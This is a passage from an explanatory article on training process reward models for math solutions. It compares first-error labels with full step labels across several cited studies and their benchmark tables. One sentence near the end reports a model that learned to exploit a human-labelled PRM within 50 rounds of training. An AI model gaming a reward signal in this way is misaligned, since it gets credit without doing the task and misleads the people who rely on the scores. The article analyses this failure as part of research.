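A PRM learns from labelled steps, but a first-error label doesn't cover the steps after that error. Developers either leave those steps out of training or mark them all wrong.

### Two ways to train on the same label

A PRM gives each step *t* a probability qₜ that it is correct. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is large when the model is confident and wrong. A step labelled correct adds −log qₜ to the loss, and a step labelled wrong adds −log(1 − qₜ). If the first error is at step *j* and the developers leave out everything after it, the loss for the solution is

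L = −log q₁ − … − log qⱼ₋₁ − log(1 − qⱼ)

This is the standard objective as Gadetsky and colleagues describe it, except that they write it as a likelihood to maximise. If the developers mark the later steps wrong instead, the loss gains a term −log(1 − qₜ) for every step after *j*. In the pen-shop solution *j* is 1, which gives:

| Treatment of later steps | Loss for the pen-shop solution |
|---|---|
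| Left out | −log(1 − q₁) |
| All marked wrong | −log(1 − q₁) − log(1 − q₂) − log(1 − q₃) − log(1 − q₄) − log(1 − q₅) − log(1 − q₆) − log(1 − q₇) |
| Labelled by the local-validity rule | −log(1 − q₁) − log q₂ − log q₃ − log q₄ − log(1 − q₅) − log q₆ − log(1 − q₇) |

The critic learns nothing about steps 4 and 5 from the first version, because the loss is the same whether it accepts both, rejects both or confuses them. A typical PRM reads from left to right, so its score for step 1 doesn't depend on the later text. Leaving steps 2 to 7 out of its loss therefore has the same effect as deleting them.

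A critic trained on first-error labels still scores the steps after the first error when someone uses it. But every labelled step in its training data came after steps that were all correct, so it has not been trained to judge a step that follows a mistake.

The second version teaches the critic that steps 4 and 5 are both wrong. Step 5 does add the costs incorrectly, but step 4 lists them correctly. Suppose the critic starts out judging both steps well, with q₄ = 0.9 and q₅ = 0.2. Step 4 then adds 2.3 to the loss and step 5 adds only 0.2, so training pushes hardest against the critic's correct judgment of step 4. Once the critic has found the mistake in step 1, it can also get the other six labels right without reading those steps, so it has no need to check the addition in step 5.

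These labels are accurate under the prefix rule, but not as judgments of single steps.

The training reward that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use has the same effect. For a flawed proof, it is

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

where R_c is the share of correct steps that the critic accepts, R_i is the share of wrong steps that it rejects, and V is 1 if it gives the right verdict on the whole proof. Multiplying the two shares stops the critic from earning the step reward by giving every step the same label. That safeguard fails when the first step is wrong, because every step then counts as wrong and R_c is set to 1. On the pen-shop solution, a critic that marked exactly the three native errors would therefore earn 0.6 instead of the full 1.0.

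### A critic trained on later steps

Yang and colleagues wanted to train a PRM for long solutions in which a model makes mistakes and then corrects them. They first tested three existing PRMs on solutions with correct final answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B correctly judged 98% of the solutions with no wrong steps, but only 88% of those with a mistake that was later corrected. The corresponding figures were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B.

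To make training data, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 examples to write long solutions divided into steps. The problems came from the MATH training set and the 1983 to 2023 editions of the AIME, an American school competition. o1 then marked each step right or wrong under the propagation and cessation rules. The resulting 1.7 million samples appear to be individual steps, since a subset called "1M" comes from solutions with almost a million steps. The researchers trained a 7B PRM on these labels in a single pass.

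They compared it with the three existing PRMs and with two they fine-tuned themselves, one on PRM800K and one on the Math-Shepherd dataset. Math-Shepherd uses Monte Carlo labels. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer.

In the best-of-64 test, a PRM chose one of 64 complete solutions to each problem. In the search test, it chose each next step from eight candidates. The last column gives F1 for judging the steps of 800 solutions.

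| PRM | Best of 64, MATH500 | Search, MATH500 | Best of 64, AIME 2024 | Search, AIME 2024 | F1, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 81.6% | 75.0% | 8 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 82.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 77.8% | 70.2% | 8 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.6% | 73.8% | 5 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on Math-Shepherd | 75.8% | 70.6% | 7 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 75.8 |
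| Skywork-PRM-7B | 75.4% | 74.0% | 4 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 51.2 |
| Fine-tuned on PRM800K | 71.2% | 68.2% | 4 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 75.8 |

The new PRM came first or tied for first on every measure, though its lead in the MATH500 search test was only five problems out of 500.

In the F1 column, correct steps are the positives, so recall is the share of correct steps that a PRM accepts, and precision is the share of accepted steps that are correct. The PRM trained on PRM800K had 96.3% recall and 64.0% precision, while the new one had 80.6% recall and 85.0% precision.

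The paper doesn't report what share of the wrong steps each PRM caught, but its other figures allow an estimate. The PRM fine-tuned on Math-Shepherd accepted 99.4% of the correct steps, and 61.3% of the steps it accepted were correct, so at most about 62% of all steps were correct. If 60% were correct, the new PRM caught about 79% of the wrong steps and the one trained on PRM800K about 19%. Both estimates would be higher if fewer steps were correct.

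This large gap is what one would expect if a critic had never learned to judge steps after a mistake, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. The training sets differ in size, and the new PRM's training solutions were much longer and came from the same model that wrote the test solutions. The new PRM had also learned from o1's labels, and o1 helped to label the test set.

In a second comparison, the researchers labelled the same solutions, with almost a million steps in total, once with o1 and once by the Monte Carlo method. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, the PRM trained on o1's labels scored 78.6% and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 76.0%. Both methods labelled every step, so this tests the source of the labels and not the effect of stopping at the first error.

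### The same solutions with the later labels removed

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of stopping at the first error. They trained one PRM on all the labels and another on the same solutions with every label after the first error removed. A third PRM also used labels only up to the first error, but was trained on enough extra solutions to match the first PRM's number of labels. Each PRM then chose among 8 to 64 candidate solutions.

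| Test | Candidates | First-error labels | First-error labels, extra solutions | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 8 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| MATH500 | 16 | 77.4% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| MATH500 | 32 | 77.6% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| MATH500 | 64 | 78.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 4 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| AIME 2024 | 16 | 4 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| AIME 2024 | 32 | 5 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
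| AIME 2024 | 64 | 6 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

Critics trained on full labels did better than those trained on first-error labels in all eight comparisons that used the same solutions. With the same number of labels, the advantage disappeared on MATH500 and came to one or two problems on AIME. The main benefit of labelling later steps in this experiment was therefore more training data per solution. That matters when solutions are scarce, but there is little evidence here that critics learn something from the later labels that they can't learn from first-error labels.

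The differences are also small enough to be noise. The paper reports 79.2% in one place and 78.6% in another for what appears to be the same full-label PRM, a gap of three problems. On MATH500, full labels beat first-error labels on the same solutions by one to eleven problems.

The scoring method may also have favoured the full labels. The PRMs ranked each candidate by the score of its last step, and o1 was instructed to mark the last step by whether its answer matched the reference. The full labels therefore trained a PRM to tell right final answers from wrong ones, whereas labels that stop at the first error leave most of the wrong final answers out of training. The full-label PRM might have done better for that reason alone, even if it learned nothing from the labels on the steps in between.

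Choosing among solutions is a coarse test of what a critic has learned. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten PRMs, trained on very different kinds of labels, choose among eight solutions to each problem. The PRMs' average accuracies over three benchmarks all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, although perfect choices would have given 69.1%.

No one seems to have published a comparison of how many later errors two critics find when one is trained on first-error labels and the other on full labels for the same solutions. Yang and colleagues had two such critics and a test set with a label on every step, but reported only best-of-N results for this comparison.

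### Rewarding the analysis as well as the verdict

Kong and colleagues tested a different addition to the training signal. They used reinforcement learning to train a critic from Intern-S2-Preview-35B on expert-annotated proofs. They rewarded one version for reaching the right verdict on each proof. The other also had to match the experts' analysis, with gpt-oss-120b judging the match as it does in VerifierBench. They then added other components to the second version one at a time and tested each result on 94 held-out proofs.

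| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the analysis too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight checks per proof | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the analysis raised the true negative rate, the share of flawed proofs rejected, from 67.3% to 72.1%. The test counted only verdicts, so the critic got better at rejecting flawed proofs, not just at explaining its decisions. A critic rewarded only for its verdict can succeed by rejecting a proof for a bad reason, which may not apply to the next proof. However, the test had only 94 proofs, so the gain is fewer than five proofs.

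Both versions in the experiment learned from the same kind of annotation, in which experts analyse the whole proof but give step numbers only for errors up to the first fatal one. The result shows that rewarding a fuller account of what is wrong with a proof can help. It doesn't show whether labelling the steps after the first fatal error helps, because the experiment did not compare first-error labels with complete ones.

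The repaired proofs made a bigger difference to the overall score. Most of the additional annotated proofs were flawed, and training on them made the critic reject too many valid ones. To correct the balance, the researchers had models revise flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 revisions that passed a check. Labels that gave only the index of the first error would not have included those suggestions.

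### Why researchers still train on prefix labels

Once annotators agree on the first error, every prefix has a definite label, and they don't have to decide which later steps depend on the mistake. The labels contain everything a critic needs to learn when to reject a solution. Several methods from 2026 also use the labels' simple structure to train critics with little or no human labelling.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* starts from the fact that a solution is flawed exactly when at least one of its prefixes is. A critic can therefore learn prefix scores from a single label on the whole solution. If pₜ is the critic's probability that the first *t* steps contain an error, the method combines the probabilities into one score:

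p̂ = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σ exp(pₛ/α)

Prefixes that look flawed get more weight, and a smaller α makes the difference larger. Training compares p̂ with the label on the whole solution. For the pen-shop solution with α = 1, a critic that gave step 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other steps 0.1 would have a combined score of 0.32, while one that gave every step 0.9 would score 0.9. The solution is flawed, so training favours the second critic. Higher scores are right for prefixes, which all contain the mistake in step 1, but favouring them again discourages the critic from treating step 4 as sound.

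A critic trained on 30,000 PRM800K solutions, half of them flawed, learned only whether each solution contained an error. It scored 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to a second critic trained on the same solutions with every step from the first error onwards marked wrong. The gap was wider on a test that covered subjects such as law and physics, where the first critic scored 46.0 and the second 49.5. If step labels add so little, paying experts to locate the first error may not be worthwhile for training critics. But both tests measure only whether a critic finds the first error, so they could not have shown a benefit from labelling later steps.

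Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without correctness labels. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability a language model assigns to each sequence of signs. They then train the PRM to favor the first-error positions that the language model rates most probable when it scores several solutions together. A seven-step solution has only eight possible first-error labels, counting "no error", but 128 possible ways to mark every step right or wrong. Their PRM averaged 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model scoring one solution at a time.

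The unsupervised PRM also served as a reward for training models to solve problems. A PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels failed quickly in this role. One model learned to exploit it in fewer than 50 rounds of training, but the same model completed its training with the unsupervised PRM. Both PRMs learned to predict the first error, so stopping at the first error cannot be the whole reason the human-labeled PRM failed.

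Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues get their labels from Lean. A model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean's formal language, and the first formal step that fails marks the first error. This method produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotation. They trained one Qwen3-4B critic on these labels and another on PRM800K, with the same number of updates. On verdicts for whole *Hard2Verify* solutions, the critic trained on Lean labels had a balanced accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 63.1% for the one trained on PRM800K.

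Some of the labels mark sound steps as errors. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps from each of the two most common types of mathematical error, it judged 13 of each 30 to be sound. Lean had often rejected the formal version of a step whose mathematics was correct. If every later step is also marked wrong, one such false failure near the start of a proof makes nearly all of that proof's labels wrong.

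Lean might also be able to label later steps. It accepts a placeholder for a missing proof, so someone could replace a failed step's proof with one and have Lean check the rest as if the step's claim were true. This would give something close to local-validity labels without human annotators, at least for steps that state an explicit claim.
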